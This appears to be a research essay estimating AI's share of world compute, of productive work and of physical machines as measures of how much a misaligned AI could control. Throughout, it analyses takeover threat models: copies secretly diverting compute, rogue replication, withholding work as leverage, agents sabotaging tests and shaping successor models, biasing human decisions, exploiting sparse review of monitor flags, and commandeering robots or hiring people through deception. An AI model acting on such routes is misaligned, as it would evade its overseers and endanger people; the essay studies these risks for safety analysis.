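Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much chip capacity each of five large American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last column below divides each estimate by the 16 million H100-equivalents probably in operation that month.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
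|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million, which is 22% of 16 million or 30% of 12 million. This is in line with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 20% to 30% for the three. All five used about 38% of the 16 million.

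Much of the rest probably went to smaller AI companies, to models that anyone can download, and to systems that generate images or study proteins. A lot also went to recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses what appears in an Instagram feed. If a model runs on 10% of the world's compute, humanity could not immediately use all of the other 90% for defence, because many of those chips are selecting advertisements and their owners would need time and a reason to switch them.

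The leading developers' shares have probably grown since December 2025. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. If, over a year, each company's compute grew as fast as its spending and the world's compute grew 2.6-fold, the two companies' combined share would rise from 18% to 24%.

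Companies can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world's total for long. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. After five years they have about 80%, and from then on they can grow hardly any faster than chip production. Companies already invest close to $1 trillion a year in AI hardware and data centres, almost 1% of the world's output.

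### Owning chips, using them and directing them

The companies that use the most compute for frontier AI often own little of it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google owns the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

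A country's share of the world's compute also depends on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Chinese companies own a little over 5% of the world total by Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. Adding the central estimate would raise the 5% to between 8% and 9%, so smuggling may explain most of the difference. Neither the 10% nor the 5% includes chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, which they can generally do legally.

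Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, which built it for its own models. In 2026 the company agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. The agreement transferred the use of almost 2% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025 from one AI developer to another, without changing its owner.

The compute that matters for a takeover is the amount a misaligned model could use for its own plans before anyone stopped it. This can be far less than the amount it runs on. A copy answering a question about tax uses part of a chip, but it is working on a task that a customer chose. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers and the other half for research and training.

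Suppose a developer uses 10% of the world's compute and its model is misaligned. If copies of the model can secretly divert a hundredth of that compute to their own plans, they control 0.1% of the world's compute, and the rest of the world has 999 times as much. If they seize all of the developer's compute, the rest of the world has nine times as much.

The model might even direct more compute than its developer does. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on hardware that OpenAI doesn't operate, and Epoch AI estimates that counting this hardware would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. In our example, a similar arrangement would raise the model's possible share to 12.5%, and the rest of the world would have seven times as much. The model and the total number of chips are the same in all three cases, so we can't determine which ratio to use by counting chips.

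### Why equal amounts of compute can do unequal work

Operations per second are a rating on paper, and they leave out the time a chip needs to move data in and out of its memory. A chip can do this while it calculates, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time = the larger of (time for arithmetic) and (time for moving data)

Epoch AI worked through an example using Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Suppose 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000 in reply. On ideal hardware, the arithmetic takes about 0.15 seconds and moving the data takes about 0.92 seconds. A rack that could do arithmetic twice as fast would count as twice as much compute, but these users wouldn't get their answers any sooner. Arithmetic becomes the slower part only when the rack serves more than about 870 users at once.

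This is why Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip connections as well as arithmetic. This comparison is the basis for the figure of 4.6-fold annual growth in the capacity to run agents, against 2.6-fold for raw compute.

If we set both compute and its capacity to run agents at 1 at the start of the year, these figures mean that buyers added 1.6 units of compute and 3.6 units of agent capacity during the year. If the older chips performed as before, the new ones could run 3.6/1.6, or 2.25, times as many agents per unit of compute. Two companies with a million H100-equivalents each would have equal shares of the world's compute, but the one with the newer chips could run more than twice as many agents.

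The kind of work matters even more. Epoch AI calculated how much text Kimi K2.6 could produce running on all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are closer to what an agent handles in a long programming session. The same share of compute therefore produces one-fortieth as much text when each copy has to process a long record.

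Better software also gets more out of a chip that is already installed. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all together, which is quicker than writing them one at a time. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. One side's share of the world's useful capacity rises if only that side has the technique, but nobody's share changes if everyone uses it.

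Let s be an AI's share of raw compute, and suppose its software gets e times as much from each chip as everyone else's does. Its share of useful capacity is then

es / (es + 1 − s)

If an AI has 10% of the world's chips and its software is twice as good as everyone else's, it has 18% of the useful capacity. With 1% of the chips, it would need software 99 times as good to reach half. A lead that large would be extraordinary among companies that hire from one another and read the same papers. But a smaller lead could arise if the leading project keeps some inventions secret, as in Kokotajlo's model, and counting chips would not reveal it.

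### How the chips compare with human brains

A share of compute leaves out human thinking. One way to include it is to treat each brain as a computer, again assuming about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. This follows from the rating of 15,800 that Dean gives, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. (The figure of about a quadrillion per second applies to more precise, 16-bit numbers.) The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could therefore perform

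2 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10²² operations per second

Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, so the chips' compute equaled 0.5% of humanity's total. With 52 million H100-equivalents, it would equal 1.3%.

The brain's speed is much less certain than the number of chips. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods starts with the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. On average, a signal crosses each synapse 0.1 to 1 times per second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ crossings per second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each crossing, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second to reproduce the whole brain.

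| Operations per second for one brain | One H100 equals | 20 million H100s, as a share of 8 billion brains | 52 million H100s, as a share of 8 billion brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 200 brains | 50% | 130% |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 brains | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 10¹⁷ | One-fiftieth of a brain | 0.005% | 0.013% |

If the lowest figure is right, the world's AI chips can already perform more operations per second than all human brains together, yet people still run the world. The lowest figure may be too low, but operations per second don't measure power very well whatever the brain's speed is, because Carlsmith was estimating how much hardware would be enough with the right software, and nobody knows how to write software that uses a chip as well as a brain uses its neurons. Today's models can also need far less computation than the brain figure implies, as Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5 showed.

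Chips and brains also aren't measured alike in this comparison. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, and much of what a brain does, such as keeping the body upright, would be of no use to an AI in a data centre.

The top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's compute is 10,000 times the bottom. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the world's compute takes almost ten years to grow that much. Two people who agree on the number of chips could therefore disagree by a decade about when AI hardware will match all human brains. Growth may well slow before then, which would widen their disagreement.

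### Hardware that people can find and switch off

A share of compute can also measure how much an AI stands to lose. Soldiers can scatter and live off the land, but a large data centre is hard to hide, stays where it is and needs a constant supply of electricity. Anyone who can cut off its power can stop every copy inside. The world's AI chips draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, enough for some 870,000 American homes. Epoch AI puts the campus's computing power at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and its cost at $35 billion.

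The chips aren't becoming more scattered as their number grows. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is about 3.3-fold a year, somewhat faster than the recent growth in the world total. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since overtaken New Carlisle as the largest. The United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute on its territory, so it could in principle shut down most of the total without another country's help.

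This makes a large share of compute look like a weak position for an AI that people want to stop. A model that directed 10% of the world's chips, all in its developer's data centres, could lose them all in an afternoon. An army with 10% of the world's soldiers would be much harder to disarm.

However, the people in charge would first have to know that they had a reason to act. They may know where the chips are, but a misaligned copy working on its own plans may look like any other session. If they can't tell which copies are misaligned, they would have to stop all of them, including the ones that hospitals, banks and their own security teams depend on. Humanity's AI systems run in the same kind of buildings, often the same ones, so a general shutdown would stop both sides' systems. Losing chips also wouldn't necessarily mean losing the copies that ran on them, because a copy can restart elsewhere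 if the model file survives.

The threat of a shutdown is weaker against compute that nobody knows an AI is using. In its 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", METR discussed populations of AI agents running without anyone's permission, from thousands of human-equivalents up to millions. Such a population might need little of the world's hardware. A million human-equivalents would take up between 0.14% and 0.7% of the chips behind Li and Bye's more recent range of 140 million to 720 million full-time equivalents.

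By share of compute, this force would be outnumbered by between 140 and 720 to 1. Estimates of the world's total compute are uncertain by tens of percent, so nobody would notice from them that the force was using half a percent of the chips.

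## What does a share of productive thinking measure?

AI's share of productive cognition is the fraction of all economically useful mental work, by people and AI together, that AI does. A correct tax return counts the same whether an accountant or a model prepares it, however much computation that takes. This means we don't have to guess how many operations a brain performs, as we do when we compare the world's chips with human brains.

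We can count mental work in hours, in tasks or in money. These methods can give wildly different answers even for a single office.

### An office where AI does 90% of the tasks

Suppose an office handles 1,000 tasks a week. AI does 900 of them, mostly routine letters and checks, for 50 cents each. It runs for 15 minutes on each task, which would take a person an hour. People earning $50 an hour do the other 100, which take four hours each.

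| Unit | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Hours a person would need | 900 | 400 | 69% |
| Hours actually spent | 225 | 400 | 36% |
| Money paid | $450 | $20,000 | 2.2% |

The share of tasks depends on how finely we divide the work. If we split each of the people's four-hour tasks into four one-hour tasks, AI's share falls from 90% to 69%. Counting the hours spent makes a fast AI look unimportant. If the AI finished each task in one minute, it would do the same work but account for less than 4% of the hours.

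Money is the most misleading unit here because the AI's work is so cheap. If its price fell 13-fold in a year, the average rate Epoch AI found, the office would pay about $35 a week for the same 900 tasks. AI's share of pay would drop to 0.2%, but the office would depend on it as much as before. Hiring people to do those tasks would cost $45,000 a week. The money also goes to the company that runs the AI, so a misaligned model could not necessarily spend it, even if AI's share of pay were large.

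The number of hours a person would need to do the AI's work is the best guide to how much the office would lose without AI. But someone has to estimate that number, because no person did the work, and it is undefined for work that no person could do.

### AI's share of work in 2026

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 1,106 employed American adults in July. One in five said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analyzing data, which 7% of respondents mentioned.

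If one in five workers hands tasks to AI, that doesn't mean AI does one-fifth of the work, because someone who hands over a single small task counts as much as someone who hands over ten. AI also rarely does a whole task. Among people who design software, 57% use AI for it, but only 10% have it do all or nearly all of the work. For each of the other nine tasks in the survey, the share who have AI do all or nearly all of the work is below 7%.

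Adoption rates are an even weaker measure of the share of work. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Allen (2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. In a separate survey, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. A firm can count as an adopter because of one employee, and employees can use AI without their managers knowing.

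Hours saved come closer to measuring AI's share of productive thinking. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports how much longer AI users thought their work would have taken without it. A quarter said less than an hour, and 31% said one to two hours. If AI saves two hours for someone who works 40, that week's work would have taken 42 hours without it, so AI did 2/42, or about 5%, of the work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found a larger saving of nearly 7 hours a week, which makes AI's share about 15%, again assuming a 40-hour week. Both figures rest on people's own estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI, which could be far off. In Epoch AI's survey, about one in six tasks that people did with AI's help took longer than before.

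The share is tiny when measured by revenue. Stewart gives annual revenue, at recent rates, of $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and about $11 billion for six leading Chinese developers combined. These add up to $116 billion, about 0.1% of the world's output. The total is only a rough guide because it leaves out Google and includes revenue from chatbots that people use for fun. Investment in computing infrastructure is much larger, at 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026 according to Epoch AI, but that money pays for the capacity to do work, much of it in the future.

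AI does far more of the work inside the companies that develop it than it does elsewhere. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labor in mid-August 2026, and 5.7 by November. AI's share of the combined AI and human time therefore rose from 76% to 85% in about three months.

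However, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI was counting how long its agents ran, including agents that other agents had started. The figure of 3.1 workdays means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, not the output of 3.1 researchers. Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's statement that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If OpenAI's 5.7 workdays included that much waiting, only 1.1 would be left, and AI's share of the hours would fall to 53%.

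Companies usually report how much of their code AI wrote. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. At Anthropic the figure is now above 90%. AI companies are not typical, though. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) contrasts Google with a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. The survey figure includes code that people wrote with AI's help, so the real gap may be wider.

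AI can also write most of the code without working alone. Human developers at Google still review the code that AI generates, The Decoder reports. Anthropic rates its research and development work on a six-level scale of automation. On more than 90% of the work, AI at least "collaborates", meaning agents do large pieces while people direct them closely and put the results together. AI "leads" 26% of the work, up from about 1% early in the year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes work at this level as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. AI doesn't work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

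### Why a large share might bring power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of the world without any AI planning it. They think governments and companies now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that these institutions need people. Companies, for example, need people to make their products and then buy them with the wages they earned. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

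Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars. This limits even a dictator, because soldiers and police can refuse orders. If AI systems did this work, refusals and strikes would matter much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on their citizens for work and taxes, so they have less reason to listen to them.

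Competition would push everyone in this direction. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did the same might fall behind its enemies. Workers who expected AI to take over their occupation would stop training for it, which would make it harder to return the work to people. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income might not solve the problem either, because people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

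People might still live well for a while. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if humans grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities.

If this argument is right, AI's share of productive thinking is a good measure of how much bargaining power people have lost, but it doesn't show who has gained it. If AI did 95% of the world's mental work, power might pass to the companies that owned the AI, to a few governments, or to the AI systems themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if each system did what its users asked, so their scenario doesn't require a misaligned AI. It gives us a reason to fear a large AI share, but not to treat that share as the size of a misaligned AI's army.

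### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this scenario leaves out most of what people do when they feel threatened. Its feedback loops all make the situation worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organize, form coalitions and fight over AI, as they have over earlier technologies. They may do so long before AI is powerful enough to justify it, because people act on what they believe, just as bank customers who fear a healthy bank will fail can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Jedlička calls a similar upheaval, set off by the mere expectation of very advanced AI, a "social singularity".

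Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist. They argued that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and that countries that held back on AI would fall behind those that didn't. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. But Jedlička has found a real gap in their argument, because they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be.

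He doesn't fill it, however. He lists ways a trend can change direction, but he doesn't show that this one will. Conflict can also speed up a technology. In one of his own examples, the Manhattan Project's success led the American government to spend heavily on military science. His objection seems strongest for the early years, when employers and governments still need people and a strike or a lost election can hurt them. Such protests might achieve nothing once AI does nearly all the work.

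The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government with other income can keep listening to its citizens. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, and nobody has yet seen how a government behaves when it doesn't.

### Doing the work and directing it

A misaligned AI could use only part of the work that AI does, because most copies are busy with their users' tasks and many are rival companies' models. Revenue gives a rough idea of how the work is divided among developers' models. Stewart's revenue figures add up to $116 billion, of which Anthropic receives about 56%, OpenAI 34% and the six Chinese developers 9%. If AI did half of the world's mental work, divided in these proportions, Anthropic's models would do 28% of all mental work, OpenAI's 17% and the Chinese models 5%. People would do the other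 half, which is more than any one developer's models would do. If every copy of Anthropic's models turned against people but the rivals' models kept working for them, the human side would still have 72% of the mental work.

Directing work means deciding what it is for. An engineer who asks a model to write a program directs the work, although the model does nearly all of it. Pistillo and colleagues divide the handover of AI research to AI into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, and they find that the handover of decisions is the least advanced. People still choose the broad directions and approve major steps such as releasing a model. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". Fortune (2026) reported that the company defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated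 researcher that can set its own research questions by March 2028.

A misaligned model might direct almost none of a company's work even if AI does 90% of it on human instructions. But people may direct less than they think. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which AI agents advised people while secretly favoring one option. People chose that option 86% of the time, although some would presumably have chosen it anyway. People also review little of AI's work. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag one or two of every thousand session records as possibly harmful, or roughly 100,000 a week, and employees read about 50 of those. When an employee approves a plan that one AI wrote and another checked, the employee is formally in charge, but a misaligned model might have made the real decision.

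We can't assume a misaligned model would control the 26% of work that AI leads at Anthropic. Its share would be close to zero if supervisors noticed whenever the work strayed from its purpose, and could exceed 26% if they approved whatever the model proposed.

### Could people manage if an AI stopped working?

An AI can also gain power by withdrawing its work, as a union does when it calls a strike. This gives it leverage, because people who need the work may give the AI what it wants. Directing the work gives it force, which doesn't require anyone to give in. For example, an AI that directs enough copies can break into computer networks or earn money for its own plans.

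Leverage depends on how much people lose without the work and how long they take to replace it. Let a be AI's share of the work, measured in the hours a person would need. If AI stopped and people had to do everything, they would have to work

1 / (1 − a)

times as many hours as before. With a share of 5%, they would work about 5% longer, which most offices could manage with some overtime. With a share of 50%, their hours would double. The people in the imaginary office, where the share was 69%, would have to work more than three times as long, and at 90% they would have to work ten times as long. Leverage therefore grows much faster than the share does once AI does most of the work.

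People also need to know how to do the work, and in software many still do. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) finds that people make almost nine in ten of the later changes to code that AI agents wrote. But code is harder to take over when its author isn't around to explain it, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that once an agent's session ends, there is no colleague left to ask about the change. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people will stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, taking the work back will become harder each year.

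If a model refused to work, people wouldn't have to do all of its work themselves. The owner of its chips could load an older model or a competitor's model onto them, perhaps within hours for ordinary tasks. The replacement might be somewhat worse, but unlike a replacement for a striking human, it wouldn't need years of training. A single model therefore has much less leverage than one would expect from its share of the work. A misaligned model would have more leverage if models from every major developer stopped together, which would require cooperation between rival systems, or if it had locked people out of the chips, which would require force.

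A strike would also reveal which model was misaligned. People who had trusted it would have a strong reason to replace it permanently, even if that were very expensive. So openly withdrawing its work may be a poor strategy for an AI that can direct that work in secret.

The kind of work also matters, and a total share doesn't measure it. Air traffic controllers are a tiny part of any country's workforce, but they can stop its flights in a day. An AI that did 1% of a country's mental work by running the power grid could have more leverage than one that wrote all the country's advertisements.

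Pistillo and colleagues warn that misaligned agents inside an AI company could influence the training of the next model so that it shared their goals, and could sabotage the tests meant to reveal this. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. If they never paused, they would work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees, which is only about 0.1% of the number of knowledge workers in the United States. Yet if these agents were misaligned and could shape their successor unnoticed, their goals could spread to every copy of the new model, including the copies working for other people.

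## Does force depend on control of physical machines?

The case for counting actuators is that an AI can hurt or rule people only if something moves in the physical world, such as a valve, a lorry, a drone or a human hand. If AI agents secretly shaped the next model, they would have changed only the numbers in a file, and the new model would still need a way to act physically. A plan to seize a port has to be carried out by people or machines, and even a cyberattack on a power grid works by opening switches that engineers installed.

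Unlike a soldier, a copy of an AI has no body, so counting the machines an AI controls looks like a natural replacement for counting soldiers. It is also the measure by which AI looks weakest today.

### How many machines there are

The best statistics cover factories and come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. That is about one for every thousand people of working age. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, but the total grew by roughly 400,000, so about 200,000 old ones must have gone out of service. China accounted for 59% of the new installations.

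For most other machines, the available figures are for yearly production or sales. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated production in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI. The IFR publishes sales figures for service robots, which work outside factories.

| Kind of machine | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million | In use in 2025 |
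| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 | Sold in 2025 |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | Made in 2025 |
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | Made in 2025 |
| Drones of all kinds | 16 million | Made in 2025 |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | Made in 2025 |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. An AI that took over all 33 million would control more than six times as many machines as one that took over every factory robot, but it would be much less dangerous.

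Even the number of humanoids is uncertain. Reuters (2026), in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, reports the IFR's first count, which covers industrial and professional use in 2025 and leaves out consumer and military machines. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide count of 19,100, another of more than 22,000, and an industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report that a different Chinese industry group puts China's shipments above 40,000. Many humanoids don't do productive work. The IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that research institutions and companies generating training data for AI bought many of those sold in 2025. Carmakers were trying out at most a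 few dozen per plant.

Military drones are hard to count because armies use them up. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. The number in existence at any moment depends on how long each one lasts:

stock = yearly production × average life in years

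Ukraine has about 830,000 drones at a time if they last a month on average between leaving the factory and being lost, or about 190,000 if they last a week.

The machines in that total also differ greatly. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) puts this year's production of first-person-view drones at 8 to 9 million. These are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually into a target a few miles away. Russian troops used to attack in groups of 30 to 50, but the number of these drones has changed that. Long-range drones, which can reach cities deep inside Russia, are much rarer. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) gives current production as about 300 a day, or roughly 110,000 a year, which is about 1% of Zelensky's total.

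Remotely controllable vehicles are the least well-defined group. The IFR counts robots that move goods, of which companies sold 117,000 in 2025, but not cars or lorries. A count of all cars with an internet connection would be far larger, but it would be too high, because a car that downloads maps and unlocks its doors on command doesn't necessarily allow remote steering.

### Which machines could an AI command by itself?

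An AI can use a machine without human help only if software can operate the controls and nobody has to be next to the machine. Most of the machines counted above need someone next to them for at least part of their work. Somebody has to charge a first-person-view drone, attach the explosive and carry it within range. An AI that hijacked the pilot's controls would control the drone only for the last few minutes of the flight. A long-range drone can do more on its own, but only after a crew has fuelled and launched it.

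A typical industrial robot is a fixed arm that works on parts delivered to it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) explains that older arms had ample strength and precision but could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. AI is removing that limitation. Language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and other AI systems can fold laundry with simple grippers. Binder also points to machines that people have operated remotely for decades, including manipulators for radioactive material and underwater vehicles. If a person can do skilled work through such a machine, a sufficiently capable AI should be able to do it too.

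The number of machines within an AI's reach could rise quickly without anybody building more. How many it needs depends on what it is trying to do. Stopping a car factory might take one command to its control system, but running the factory takes deliveries, repairs and people who know what to do when a conveyor jams. An AI with access to a million machines might therefore be able to cause enormous disruption but not to keep a single town supplied.

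### Borrowing human hands

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky suggests that AIs without bodies could be dangerous because people may simply give them control of machines. As AI spreads through the economy, companies might use it to operate large numbers of cars and robots, and armed forces might use it to operate drones and aircraft. Misaligned AIs that were biding their time would come to control more machines.

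He also thinks AIs could manage even if people were more cautious, by paying for human help or winning it through deception, threats or honest promises. They could persuade a manufacturer to build robots with backdoors, and the manufacturer might not know whom it was working for. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilization with only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about AIs in the same position.

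Human labour is easy to buy. At $30 an hour, a billion dollars pays for 33 million hours, or about 17,000 people working full time for a year. That is more than twice the number of humanoid robots in the IFR's count for 2025, and the people would be far more useful.

But someone who takes a job installing servers hasn't agreed to fight a war. Workers who don't know the real purpose can do only things that look innocent, and any who find out can resign or call the police. They are a poor match for the conquistadors' native allies, who knew whom they were fighting and had their own reasons for it. Karnofsky also suggests that AIs might make a deal with a government. That is a closer match, because the government would bring its own soldiers and weapons and might want the same enemies defeated.

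For this reason, Karnofsky's answer seems stronger for the early part of a takeover than for the end. An AI that needs a warehouse, a power connection and laboratory equipment can probably hire people to provide them. But to defeat the world's armies, it would need machines that obey it or people willing to fight for it.

### Relying on human infrastructure

In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI wouldn't need its own industrial base at first, because it could "piggyback on human infrastructure" for as long as necessary. They think it could run on our computers and take over existing industrial machines. It could then use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until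 it no longer needed anything from us.

They compare this with our own history, in which a few humans started out naked on the savannah and eventually built a technological civilization. In their view, a superintelligence would start in a much better position and with a much better mind. The comparison leaves out that those humans had hands and could feed themselves from the start, whereas an AI's computers stop within hours or days if nobody keeps the electricity on.

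A sceptical commenter on Karnofsky's post argues that an AI that defeated humanity and caused civilization to collapse would die when the power stations failed. To survive, it would have to either replace people with robots or force them to work, and the commenter thinks forcing them would take robots too. Robots would have to staff the power stations, drive lorries, bring fuel from the reserves to the filling stations, collect materials and run a factory that makes more robots. The AI would also need spare robots in case a hurricane flooded that factory. The commenter thinks this would take at least many thousands of human-shaped robots and that "a million would likely suffice".

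Another commenter replies that the AI wouldn't have to reproduce the whole human economy. It could use scrap metal, salvaged parts and the existing stock of chips, and it wouldn't matter if the AI took 30 years to start making its own chips.

Whether chips would last that long depends on how fast they fail. If a fraction x fails each year and nothing replaces them, the fraction left after 30 years is (1 − x)³⁰. At a 5% annual failure rate, 21% would be left, which could still support a large population of copies. At 15%, less than 1% would be left. The AI could save chips by keeping some switched off as spares, but it would still need cooling, electricity and somebody or something to swap the broken parts. The reply makes new chip factories less urgent, but it doesn't remove the need for robots.

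The sceptic's objection that there aren't enough robots may stop being true within a few years. Bank of America, cited by Reuters, expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grow at a steady rate between those two years, the total ever shipped will pass a million during 2029. Those robots would have many owners and might not be able to repair a power station. But a claim that robots can't do the work would have to rest on their abilities, not their number.

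An AI might wait for enough machines. The sceptical commenter thinks waiting is dangerous for it, because people would keep building other AIs, and one of those might act first. If so, the AI would have to choose between acting early with too few machines and acting later with more competitors.

### How fast could the number of robots grow?

The stock of industrial robots is growing 9% a year, which doubles it about every eight years. At that rate, going from 5 million robots to 5 billion, one for every person of working age, would take ten doublings, or 80 years.

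Binder estimates how fast machines could multiply if AI could do all the thinking and robots all the physical work. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and calculates the fastest possible growth if the economy puts everything it makes into further growth. He finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar rate for robots in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought. They expect an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers, to raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

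If the economy doubled every year, ten doublings would take ten years instead of 80. But Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, because there are few robots today and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He expects robot production to grow faster, from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

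Denain and Rivière are more cautious, partly because they assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion. Among the past emergencies they looked at, American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. The United States took four years to start a synthetic rubber industry from near zero, even with huge government funding. More recently, drone deliveries to the Ukrainian defence ministry's procurement agency have reached almost 3.7 times the level of the same period in 2025, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. The ministry partly credits foreign support, so the agency's deliveries may have grown faster than the country's production.

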